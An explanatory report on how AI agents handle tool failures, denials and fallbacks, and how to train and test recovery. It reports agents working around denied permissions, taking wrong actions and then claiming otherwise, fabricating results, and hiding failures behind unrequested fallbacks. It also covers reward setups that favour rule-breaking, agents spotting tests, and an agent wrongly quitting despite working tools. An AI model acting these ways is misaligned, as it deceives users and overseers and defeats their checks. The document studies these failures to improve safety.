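The argument for wider discretion is that no list covers every emergency, and some people will die because of what it leaves out. An agent facing an unlisted emergency can still raise the alarm through every channel it has. Whether it should have wider discretion when no human can respond depends on how often it would judge such emergencies correctly. The misuse of break-glass options suggests that current agents would often be wrong, so adding to the list after each near miss seems safer for now than trusting their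 judgement.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Some fallbacks reduce what a system can do. When an automatic check flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. Someone whose harmless question triggers the check still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the system refused. Developers can therefore set a lower threshold for switching, which lets the check catch more dangerous requests.

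Falling back to a weaker model resembles Simplex, but Simplex's backup controller is safer because engineers have verified what it does. A weaker model is safer only against harms that take more ability than it has, such as designing new malware. It may be no better than a stronger model at respecting a denied permission. GPT-4o mini, a small model, carried out most of the denied high-risk actions in the tests by Lian and colleagues, even when its instructions forbade them.

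Switching to a weaker model is also riskier for an agent than for a chatbot. Suppose a check flags a request when an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database. The weaker model would take over the half-finished job, perhaps with the same permissions, and might damage the records because it is less competent. The specification should therefore give the weaker model fewer permissions, for example by letting it read and report but not write. It should also provide a way to finish or undo the transfer.

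Deciding when to end the fallback is also difficult. If the system switches back to the stronger model at the next message, a user can split a dangerous request into parts and try again after each flag. But if it never switches back, one false alarm degrades the rest of the job.

Switching models is only one way to restrict an agent without stopping it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing or denying an action. The controlling software can pause the action, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, postpone it until some condition holds, or undo it afterwards. Permissions in this design also expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

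### Why software often lacks a known way back

The warehouse robot has a recoverable set because its motion obeys simple laws and it is usually safe once it stops. Few software tasks have either advantage. The effects of an agent's price change depend on which programs read the new price and which customers buy at it, and no formula predicts that. Stopping may not be safe either, because if an agent halts halfway through moving customer records, other programs keep reading and changing them.

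An agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email or dropping a glass. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts monitoring, rollback and human override in a layer separate from the robot's agent. In simulations where conditions changed during a task, robots without this layer always carried on unsafely, and robots with it still did so in 22.2 percent of cases.

A software agent may be unable to determine its current state. If a call times out, for example, the change may or may not have happened. He and Yu attach a unique code to each request so that the broker can later look up the outcome with the provider. They crashed the broker 25 times during or just after such a call, and it recovered the correct outcome every time without repeating a change. If a provider doesn't support these codes, the broker treats the approval as used, and the agent has to apply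 for a new one. This prevents an automatic repeat but doesn't establish whether the first attempt worked.

Designers can still create a recoverable set for some tasks. Suppose a provider keeps deleted databases for 48 hours. A deletion is recoverable as long as

time to notice + time to restore < 48 hours

If staff check the data once a day and restoring it takes 6 hours, the worst-case delay is 30 hours. Over a long weekend, 72 hours may pass before anyone checks, and the data will be gone by then. The rule fails because the delay is longer than the designers assumed, as with the robot's brakes on a slow computer.

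The monitor also has to check that recovery will still be possible after the action. Suppose an agent clearing storage space deletes the backups, which looks harmless because the live database is intact. It then deletes the database, relying on a check from that morning that found backups. A monitor that followed the Simplex rule would have to predict the state after each deletion, and it would block the second because no copy would be left to restore. For the same reason, it would block the call at PocketOS, which deleted the database and the backups together.

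## Training agents and operators for the rare case

A monitor protects only the actions connected to it. For everything else, safety depends on what the agent does when a tool fails or the host refuses a request, and most agents get little practice at that. Suppose an agent trains on 100,000 tasks, a tool fails in one task in a thousand, and a tenth of those failures leave no permitted way to finish. The agent then encounters 100 failures, including only ten where it should stop.

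### A reward for finishing

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely. If the score depends on finishing the task, an agent whose first approach is blocked learns to look for another, even when it should stop.

Penalising violations doesn't necessarily change this. Take a task that the agent can complete only by breaking a rule. Suppose completing it earns 1, stopping earns 0, and a violation costs 5 if the grader detects it, which happens 10 percent of the time. An agent that breaks the rule earns on average

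1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

and an agent that stops earns nothing. Training therefore favours the violation, although the penalty is five times the reward. If R is the reward for completing, S the reward for stopping, C the penalty and d the chance of detection, stopping pays better only when

S > R − d·C

| Change to the reward | Average for violating | Reward for stopping | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
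| None | 0.5 | 0 | Violating |
| An agent that is caught also loses the 1 for completing | 0.4 | 0 | Violating |
| The grader detects 30 percent of violations | −0.5 | 0 | Stopping |
| The penalty rises to 15 | −0.5 | 0 | Stopping |
| Stopping earns 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Stopping |

Stopping has a higher average reward than breaking the rule when detection passes 20 percent, the penalty passes 10 or the reward for stopping passes 0.5. But ten situations are too few for the average to be reliable. If the agent breaks the rule in all ten, there is a 35 percent chance that the grader never catches it and so never applies the penalty.

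A larger penalty makes the grader's mistakes more harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 4 percent of honest attempts and the penalty is 15, each honest attempt loses 0.6 on average. A task that the agent can complete honestly half the time then has an average reward of −0.1, so the agent does better by not trying.

Rewarding every stop has a similar effect. If a stop earns 0.7 and an honest completion earns 1, the agent maximizes its reward by giving up on any task that it has less than a 70 percent chance of completing honestly. Developers can avoid this by rewarding stops only when no permitted route remains. They can identify those tasks if they introduced the fault themselves.

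Better detection has the fewest drawbacks. In a simulated environment, the grader can check the results directly, as Ma and colleagues did. A grader that relies on the agent's report would reward agents for hiding violations.

### What recovery benchmarks reward

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds controlled faults to existing tests of customer-service agents and other tool-using agents. In some runs, retrying eventually works. In others, one tool stays blocked throughout and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, every route is blocked and the agent should hand the task to a person.

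Chen and colleagues excluded runs with no remaining route to completing the task from their scores, because the existing tests give no credit for a correct stop. They used such runs in training but did not reward stopping, because agents might have learned to give up too soon. In these runs, an agent could receive a reward of at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required steps it completed, and received nothing if it made the same call four or more times. This discourages pointless repetition, but an agent that stopped at once received no more than one that first tried every other tool.

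Lian and colleagues criticise how the benchmark treats access errors. It classes them as faults and, when the original route stays blocked, counts switching to an equivalent tool as the correct recovery. Switching is right if a credential has expired, but it is a violation if someone has withheld access on purpose.

The detours in Bench2Robust look harmless. For example, one tool the researchers added to the retail tasks finds a product by its name instead of its number. But an agent may carry the habit of taking detours into other work. In runs with access errors, the success rate rose from 13.5 percent to 36 percent after training, with written recovery advice also available to the agent. These scores don't measure whether the agent also became more likely to work around a denial.

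Lian and colleagues wrote their test scenarios in pairs that differ only in the reason for the failure, and these pairs would suit training too. A grader could reward switching after a fault and stopping after a denial, so an agent that always switched or always stopped would not earn a high score.

### Stopping in time

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to test whether agents abstain when they should. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or query. The two differ by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a record that contradicts another. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

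Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled 59.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7 percent. On average, the models got 80.6 percent of the tasks right when the right choice was to act and 59.1 percent when it was to hold back. Among the reasons to hold back, a broken tool was one of the easier ones to recognise, with about 56 percent of pairs correct, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28 percent.

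Seven models stopped too late when asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions: they cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the wrong action and then claimed it had not. Three models tried to send a $5 million payment, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

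In another 18 percent of those runs, the agent did no harm but never told the user that it had stopped. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, which is reasonable because a user who hears nothing may assume that the job is done. But counting them this way means that the 59.1 percent figure understates how often agents avoided harm.

The agents were no more cautious when a task would have altered the simulated environment, declining 63 percent of those tasks and 62 percent of those that only asked for information. Among tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures occurred when the agent carried on after a tool had returned the relevant evidence.

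Successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back. Training that rewards finishing a task could be the cause, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because it does not cover how the companies trained their models.

Developers can also tell an agent that stopping is acceptable. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes that agents quit when they lack confidence. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude gives more detailed guidance on obstacles such as a failed test, a refused permission or a confirmation step that causes delay. Claude should beware of reasoning its way towards finishing some version of the task, and should be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard does not apply. It may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. The constitution treats this as much better than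 getting around a safeguard.

The constitution also recognises that waiting for a person can greatly delay work. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working meanwhile, or make its choices easy to reverse. The best time to pause is just before a destructive action. An agent that followed this advice would have checked the new flight before cancelling the old one.

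AgentAbstain provides only indirect evidence on whether such guidance works. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0 percent) than at acting (76.5 percent). But Gemini 3.1 Pro held back correctly 22 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash, a difference that Anthropic's constitution can't explain. To measure the effect of the guidance on obstacles, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

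### A separate policy for danger

Robotics researchers have tried dividing the work between two learned controllers, so that the one that gets out of danger earns nothing for finishing the task. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a *task policy* to do the job and a *recovery policy* to return the robot to safety. (A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation.)

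A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk Q of taking action a in state s. Let c be 1 if the robot is already violating a constraint, such as hitting a wall, and 0 otherwise. Then

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·(expected Q at the next step)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to more distant dangers. The method works as follows.

1. The researchers collect examples of violations, for instance under human supervision, and use them to train the critic and the recovery policy.
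2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If Q for that action is no higher than a chosen threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it carries out the recovery policy's action.
4. All three networks learn from the result. The task policy learns as if its own proposal had led to what happened.

Without the last rule, the task policy could keep proposing the same dangerous action, because it would never learn to associate that proposal with the interruption.

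Suppose γ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the risk is 0.26, and the task policy stays in charge. If the robot needs seven steps to brake, the switch comes too late, so γ and the threshold have to give the recovery policy enough time to act.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five others that trained a single policy for both performance and safety. Their method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated settings, and 3 times better on a physical robot avoiding obstacles.

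The recovery policy trains on dangerous situations, so they are no longer rare in its data. It has the same role as the backup controller in a Simplex system but lacks the safety guarantee, because the critic used examples to learn where recovery is possible. The critic may assign a low risk to a danger missing from those examples.

Software developers could borrow this division of labour by training a separate model to take over after a failure. They would reward it for leaving files and permissions in a safe state, but not for completing the user's task. They would need many examples of violations to train it, and would have to simulate them because real ones, such as deleting a company's customer database, would do too much damage.

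### Language models and injected faults

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 937 retail tasks with faults added. Before this training, the model succeeded on 402 other retail tasks 64.3 percent of the time when every tool worked and 20.1 percent of the time with faults.

The researchers also wrote notes for the agent that listed which tools could replace which and gave rules for retrying, checking and stopping, along with estimates of how often agents had recovered from each kind of error. The system updated the estimates after every task.

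| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success with faults (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, without notes | 20.1 |
| Trained, without notes | 26.4 |
| Untrained, with notes | 36.9 |
| Trained, with notes | 40.8 |

Training alone recovered about a seventh of the loss, and the notes alone recovered more than a third. When nothing was broken, the model trained to recover and given notes did about as well as the untrained one.

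In this severe test, up to 40 percent of calls went wrong, with at most five random faults per task. When only 5 percent of calls went wrong, training and notes together raised success from 53.2 to 62.2 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give a somewhat different gain.

Little of the trained skill carried over to other kinds of work. When the agent had no notes for the new setting, training on retail tasks raised its scores by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of tool use, but produced no clear gain on telecom tasks.

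According to Chen and colleagues, NoisyAgent adds faults during reinforcement learning on a planned schedule, and PALADIN trains on recordings of failures annotated with the right recovery. RobustBench-TC trains on disturbances other than tool failures, which it uses only for testing afterwards. None of the three controls whether retrying, switching or stopping is the correct response in a given case, so none can reward each response in the cases where it is correct.

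Detailed instructions can achieve part of the same result without training. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested six small models with a procedure for each kind of database failure. After a timeout, for example, the model was told to apologise and ask the user to try again. On one set of requests, the share of failed lookups in which a model invented a result fell from about 41 to 20 percent. The published averages are lower, at 30.5 and 15.3 percent, apparently because they include lookups that worked. One model, Phi-3, invented results more often with the full procedure than with a simple instruction to be honest.

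Recovery advice can also do harm when nothing is wrong. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's average score in a simulated online shop fell from 0.364 to 0.296 when its instructions always included a list of lessons from earlier failures. In one run, the agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

Sentry instead keeps the lessons outside the agent's instructions and supplies at most five when it detects a matching failure. Ji and colleagues copied agents at 200 points where Sentry was about to step in, then gave one copy the advice and let the other continue without it. The advice raised the recovery rate from 33.5 to 60.5 percent. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in the rest. These results were better than those of the interruptions that Vasudev and colleagues studied.

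Sentry saves a new lesson after it judges that the agent has recovered from the failure and resumed progress. It does not check whether the new approach was permitted, so it could save a workaround for a denial as a success and suggest it to the agent later. A system that learns from its own recoveries therefore needs the host to label which failures were denials.

### Pilots and the familiar drill

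For decades, airlines have trained people for rare emergencies. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and attributes much of the improvement to training. As emergencies become rarer, pilots depend more on simulators to practise them.

In 2013 the psychologist Casner and the airline pilots Geven and Williams tested how well this practice carries over. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and first presented emergencies the way pilots knew them from training, including a stall and an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the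 Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

The pilots had just given the right responses, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors. Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which ordinary drills do not require. The copilots of Air France 447 had also trained for a loss of speed readings in an exercise they knew was coming.

Varied practice seems to help. In another simulator test, ten airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures that varied and came without full warning, while ten others practised with repetitive, predictable ones. The first group took longer to identify the failures during practice but later handled a new emergency better. Success in a routine drill can therefore be a poor guide to whether training has worked.

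People who supervise agents could practise the same way. Suppose one approval request in 10,000 is dangerous and a supervisor reads 100 a day. The supervisor will see a dangerous one about every 100 working days. Anthropic's testers missed most of their dangerous requests even in a single session. An employer could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests once or twice a day, vary their form and timing, and tell supervisors which ones they missed.

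### Agents trained on a fixed list of faults

An agent that always sees a timeout as the same line of text may learn to respond to that line, much as the pilots had learned the drill. If a new service uses different wording for the error, or returns only half the data, the agent may not recognise the problem. Developers can vary the wording, the timing and the tool that fails, combine faults, and include many runs in which nothing fails. They can also include denials and faults that are easy to mistake for each other.

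The weak transfer in Bench2Robust is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the airline and telecom tasks differed from the retail ones in much more than their faults. A closer equivalent to the pilot study would keep the tasks the same and change only how each fault appeared.

An agent can practise on thousands of varied faults in a day, while a pilot gets a few simulator sessions a year. Pilots also need practice at staying calm, which agents do not. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) report in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* that startle can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. They distinguish startle from surprise, a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive, which can occur without startle. Agents can encounter that kind of mismatch too.

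Every copy of an agent has the same gaps in its training, whereas a gap in one pilot's training puts only one cockpit at risk. Developers therefore have more reason than airlines to look for faults that the training left out.

Varied practice would also leave part of the agents' problem unsolved. The 747 pilots wanted to land safely but had trouble recognising what was wrong, whereas many of the agents in AgentAbstain had already received the evidence and went ahead. Training on more kinds of fault will not change that if the reward is still 1 for completing the task and 0 for stopping.

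## Finding out whether a fallback works before it is needed

A fallback that worked when it was built may not work two years later. Suppose a company keeps a second scanner for when its main one is down. Over those two years, the company moves its files to a new format, replaces the agent's model and renews the main scanner's access key. Engineers would notice within minutes if one of these changes broke the main scanner, because uploads would stop, but nobody would notice a broken second scanner until the main one failed.

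The longer a fallback goes untested, the more likely it is to be broken. If there is a 3 percent chance each month that some change breaks it, the chance that it still works after two years is 0.97^24, or about 48 percent. If engineers instead test it every month and fix any faults they find, it will be broken only about 1.5 percent of the time. This assumes that the test would reveal the fault. For example, checking only that the second scanner responds would not reveal that it can't read the new files.

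Even a plain stop needs trying out. The kill switch on the drone at Goodwood did nothing when its pilot used it.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argues that it is usually better to have no fallback. Like Ewerlof, he does not count switching to an identical spare server as a fallback, and he also excludes retries.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started to show shipping speeds, which its web servers looked up in a database that the warehouses also used. The database could not keep up, so the team gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for some months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. A fault that should only have hidden the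 shipping speeds took down the whole site and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide.

A test that switched off one cache would not have revealed the problem, because the overload happened only when many caches failed together. Gabrielson adds that such bugs can stay hidden for years, and by the time they appear, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it works. He also questions the logic of the design, which relied on direct database requests when the cache failed, even though the team had added the cache because the database could not handle them.

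That objection applies to fallbacks that have to carry the full normal load indefinitely, but it is weaker for those that only have to last a short time. For example, holding a fixed nose angle and thrust setting is a good way to fly for three minutes without speed readings, even though it would be a poor way to cross the Atlantic. Gabrielson's evidence also comes from one company's experience and doesn't count the outages that fallbacks prevented.

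Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program try again. It also sends out some data in advance. For instance, its servers receive access credentials that last for many hours, so they keep working if the system that distributes credentials fails. When Amazon can't avoid a fallback, it runs the fallback as often as possible in normal service. The company with two scanners could do this by sending one report in every hundred to the second scanner.

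Returning an error works only if the caller can wait. Gabrielson acknowledges that an airport needs a fallback when its display boards go out, because passengers still have to find their gates. Staff write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and soon out of date. An aircraft crew without speed readings and an agent halfway through moving customer records have even less choice about using a fallback. If an agent can stop, Gabrielson's advice to return an error is sound, and the company can spend its effort on a better scanner.

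### Error handling that nobody had run

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines. In 48 of these failures, all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of those 48, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly.

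Many of the mistakes were elementary. In a quarter of the 48 catastrophic failures, the error-handling code did nothing or only logged the error. In another case, programmers had left a "TODO" note in place of the error-handling code, which took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In 23 percent, the code was specific to the system but so wrong that running it once would have exposed the fault.

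The study's figure of 44 in 48 is good evidence that untested fallbacks account for a large share of the worst failures in these systems, but it does not show how often a fallback fails once it starts. The systems are built to survive the loss of a component, so a small error rarely becomes a catastrophe unless the handling fails too. Among the less severe failures, only 25 percent involved bad error handling. Yuan and colleagues also point out that their sample leaves out all the errors the software handled correctly.

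Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to an event that would trigger it. Testers often inject errors at random instead, but this may never reach rarely used code. For an agent, engineers would list every fallback and design at least one fault to trigger each one.

Developers can only list the fallbacks they know about. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke complains that coding agents add fallbacks nobody asked for. If a developer asks for a program that groups wiki pages by topic using a clustering algorithm, the agent often adds a simpler method in case the algorithm fails, such as sorting the page names alphabetically. The developer gets groups of pages either way, and may not realise that the algorithm has never worked. Agents also fill gaps with placeholder data or a fixed response.

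Goedecke guesses that reinforcement learning is the cause, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed during training. This is one engineer's experience and the explanation is untested, though a reward for finishing would encourage such code. Developers can limit the damage by logging each time a fallback starts and by writing tests that fail if a fallback runs when nothing is broken.

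### How many successes are enough

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time it starts. The chance that it works n times in a row, if the trials are independent, is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of successes would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

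p ≈ 3/n

A fallback that has worked 300 times without failing could still have a failure rate of about 1 percent. The table shows how long an operator would wait for that much evidence if the fallback starts once in 10,000 tasks and the agent does 1,000 tasks a day.

| Activations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 10 months |
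| 300 | 1% | 3 million | 8 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million | 82 years |

Over eight years, the company will change its model, tools and files many times, so the early successes will be weak evidence about the current system. The only practical way to get 300 relevant activations is to start the fallback deliberately.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent. For the thirteen safe flights before Air France 447, the bound was 21 percent.

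The trials also have to be independent. If testers run ten scenarios thirty times each, and each scenario always turns out the same way, they have ten trials rather than 300, and the bound is 26 percent. Testers therefore learn more by adding varied scenarios than by repeating the same ones.

If the fallback activates once in 10,000 tasks and fails in at most 1 percent of activations, it fails in at most one task in a million. That may be acceptable for an agent that files expense claims, but not for one that can delete a hospital's records.

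### Designing the fault

Fault injection triggers a fallback by making a component fail on purpose. Testers usually use a program that sits between the agent and its tools, passes most calls through, and alters the ones they choose. They make four choices, shown here for the agent that must scan a report before uploading it.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Component | The main scanner, the second scanner or the upload service |
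| Fault | The scanner times out, or it passes a file without reading it |
| Timing | Before the scan starts, or after it ends but before the result arrives |
| Persistence | One call, three calls or the rest of the run |

A fault tests the fallback only if the agent tries to use the component chosen to fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a fault that removed one tool took effect in only 71 percent of runs, because in the others the agent never called the tool. Counting those other runs as recoveries would have overstated how often the agents recovered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, avoided this problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent called first.

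Testers can base the mix of faults on real incidents, as Iannillo and colleagues did. Their mix included explicit errors, wrong or unusable content with no error message (19 percent), and delayed or missing replies (10 percent). A realistic mix gives a better estimate of average performance, but to find weaknesses, testers should include more silent faults than occur in practice.

The correct response to a fault can depend on when the fault occurs. An agent should retry a payment if the service crashed before sending the money, but not if it crashed afterwards. Timing also affects whether the agent can still recover. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, concludes that failures usually start early and often stay hidden until recovery is impossible. A test that ends soon after the fault could therefore miss the damage.

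Varying how long a fault lasts tests different skills. A fault that clears after one call shows whether the agent retries, while a lasting fault shows whether it switches to another permitted route or stops.

Every test also needs runs with the same setup but no fault, because agents vary even when nothing is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63 percent of the time. Agents reached the expected state at about the same rate after a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 40 percent. Without the fault-free runs, a tester would have attributed differences that occur anyway to the other three faults. Agents also reported a problem in 27 percent of fault-free runs, partly because the simulated services sometimes returned errors of their own.

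### Scoring three results separately

A test should record separately whether the agent finished the task, kept the protections and truthfully reported what it did, because a combined score can hide a serious failure. When Ma and colleagues varied how protective services failed, agents dropped a protection after the fault in 314 runs and still finished the task in 284 of them.

An experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* shows that a high success rate can be a warning sign. The researchers locked files that the agents needed, and at first also prevented the agents from unlocking them. When they removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. Unlocking the files was a legitimate repair because the lock was an artificial fault. If the lock had been meant to deny access, a test that measured only success would still have rewarded the agent for opening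 the files.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) scored the required steps separately from the result. Agents had to read some files, create an issue and a report in GitLab (a service for managing software projects), and then verify their work. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the issue and report were correct but the agent failed the full requirements, nearly always because it had skipped some of the reading. Skipping the reading did no harm here because the prompt supplied the text of the issue and report, but it would if the files contained a reason not to proceed.

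Simple categories work better than elaborate ones for judging whether an agent is honest about failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* first used two language models to sort runs by behaviour, such as looping or drifting from the goal, and the models agreed on 67 percent of runs. When the same models compared each final answer with the truth and marked it as correct, false or an honest failure, they agreed on 94 percent.

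When an agent reports something false, testers also need to know what evidence it had already seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that confirms a change to a booking without making it. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the booking. Another looks it up first, sees the old flight and still tells the customer that it has changed. The first agent needs to check before it reports, while the second needs to act on what it finds. In 44 runs, agents relied on false information from this kind of fault and eventually saw evidence against it. They saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of those runs.

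### What tests in 2026 found

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that are each run once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of tool fault. The four kinds combine two distinctions: the fault either produces an error message or silently returns a wrong result, and it either clears after one call or lasts. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 percent. The table shows their success rates with faults, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover.

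| Fault | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Sonnet 4.6, warned (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, clears | 49 | 76 | 60 | 65 |
| Error message, lasts | 27 | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| Silent, clears | 6 | 28 | 7 | 43 |
| Silent, lasts | 6 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Both models almost never recovered from silent faults unless the instructions warned them. Even with the warning, the recovery rate across all nine models was about 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for faults with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, another instruction, to check every result, did not change how often the agent noticed a fault.

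Newer models have this problem too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three frontier models without a safeguard reported a wrong count in 59 to 89 percent of runs with a silent fault. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often.

Recovery also improves less with model size than ordinary performance does. Across the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. The sample is small and the models come from different developers, but the result agrees with Iannillo and colleagues' finding that their larger model was no more tolerant of faults than their smaller one.

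Real emergencies often get worse before anyone fixes the first fault. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* tested two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, under these conditions in twelve simulated healthcare tasks, such as registering patients and delivering supplies. Each model went through each task five times, for 120 runs. Every run had light, medium and heavy stages. Each stage added a technical problem, a problem with the person the agent was helping, and a problem with staffing or queues, while the earlier problems remained.

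In the light stage, 104 of the 120 action plans used another way of doing the same task, and none needed a human to complete it. By the heavy stage, only 31 did, and 88 depended on a human. All the heavy-stage plans included a request for some human support, and in 102 of them the request was urgent.

This may well be the right response to trouble an agent can't handle. The researchers recorded what the agents planned, but didn't carry out the plans or judge whether they were appropriate. But if a test includes only one fault at a time, the agents will mostly cope by themselves, and a hospital could then plan for far fewer calls to its staff than it would get when several faults happen at once.

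### The same emergency, three ways

Testers can separate the effects of a fallback from those of the emergency by copying the agent when a fault occurs and running copies with the fallback, without it, and with a plain stop that ends the task and tells the user.

Suppose they do this with the upload agent in 300 varied situations where the scanner has failed. Without the fallback, the agent improvises. The results might look like this.

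| Response | Scanned and sent | Sent unscanned | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback on | 240 | 6 | 54 |
| Fallback off | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Plain stop | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Compared with improvising, the fallback prevents 84 of the 90 unscanned uploads, or 93 percent. Compared with stopping, it delivers 246 more reports but sends six of them unscanned. If an unscanned upload is more than 41 times as bad as an undelivered report (246/6), the company should still use the plain stop. The testers would have missed this if they had tested only the first two rows. They should also run the agent with the scanner working, to see how often the fallback starts needlessly.

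Xu (2026) used comparisons of this kind in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* to find out what each part of a recovery system contributes. (An idempotent action has the same effect whether it runs once or several times.) Xu recorded 96 responses from language models and replayed them through several designs under the same faults. A design that failed open carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, while one that failed closed carried out none and was no slower. But both repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases after crashes and repeated requests.

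The full design, which kept a lasting record of each action and checked with the target system after a crash, repeated no actions. When Xu removed only the check, the system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 cases where it had crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full design handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the one that failed open. It also did not complete actions it could not record, so when Xu interfered with its records, 75 of 100 cases remained unresolved. Xu ran all the tests on a single machine with a simulated target, and the 96 responses contained only 42 distinct actions, so the thousands of trials are far from independent.

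A test of whether advice helps an agent needs a comparison with a message that contains no advice. In one of Gupta's experiments, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 44 of 144 runs with the basic system, in 89 when it also received tailored advice, and in 93 when the message only invited it to take another turn. If the advice had been compared only with the basic system, it would have appeared to produce 45 extra successes.

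In Gupta's main study, the advice lowered GPT-4o mini's successes from 142 of 216 runs with the neutral message to 124. In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded only with the neutral message, it had run into a temporary rate limit. After reading the advice, it reported that it could not finish, although its tools were still available. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. That instruction may have caused the failures, but Gupta could not isolate its effect. Two other models showed no clear difference. In a separate study, the newer model GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none.

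### What a simulation leaves out

Injecting a fault doesn't recreate the conditions that would cause it. Gabrielson gives the example of a failed memory allocation. A tester can simulate one, but a real failure usually means the whole machine is short of memory, and the fallback has to run on that machine. A simulated scanner timeout also leaves everything else working, whereas in a real outage the second scanner and the messaging system the agent would use to reach the security team may be down too.

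Small tests can still find most programming errors. Yuan and colleagues found that three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures they studied. But they took their cases from databases of software bugs, which probably contain few overloads like Amazon's. A test of one car would likewise not reveal the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

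An agent may also recognise that it is being tested from clues such as fake names, round numbers or a tool that always fails on the first call. Iannillo and colleagues' software marks each injected fault so that monitoring programs can distinguish it from a real one, and testers have to keep that mark from reaching the model.

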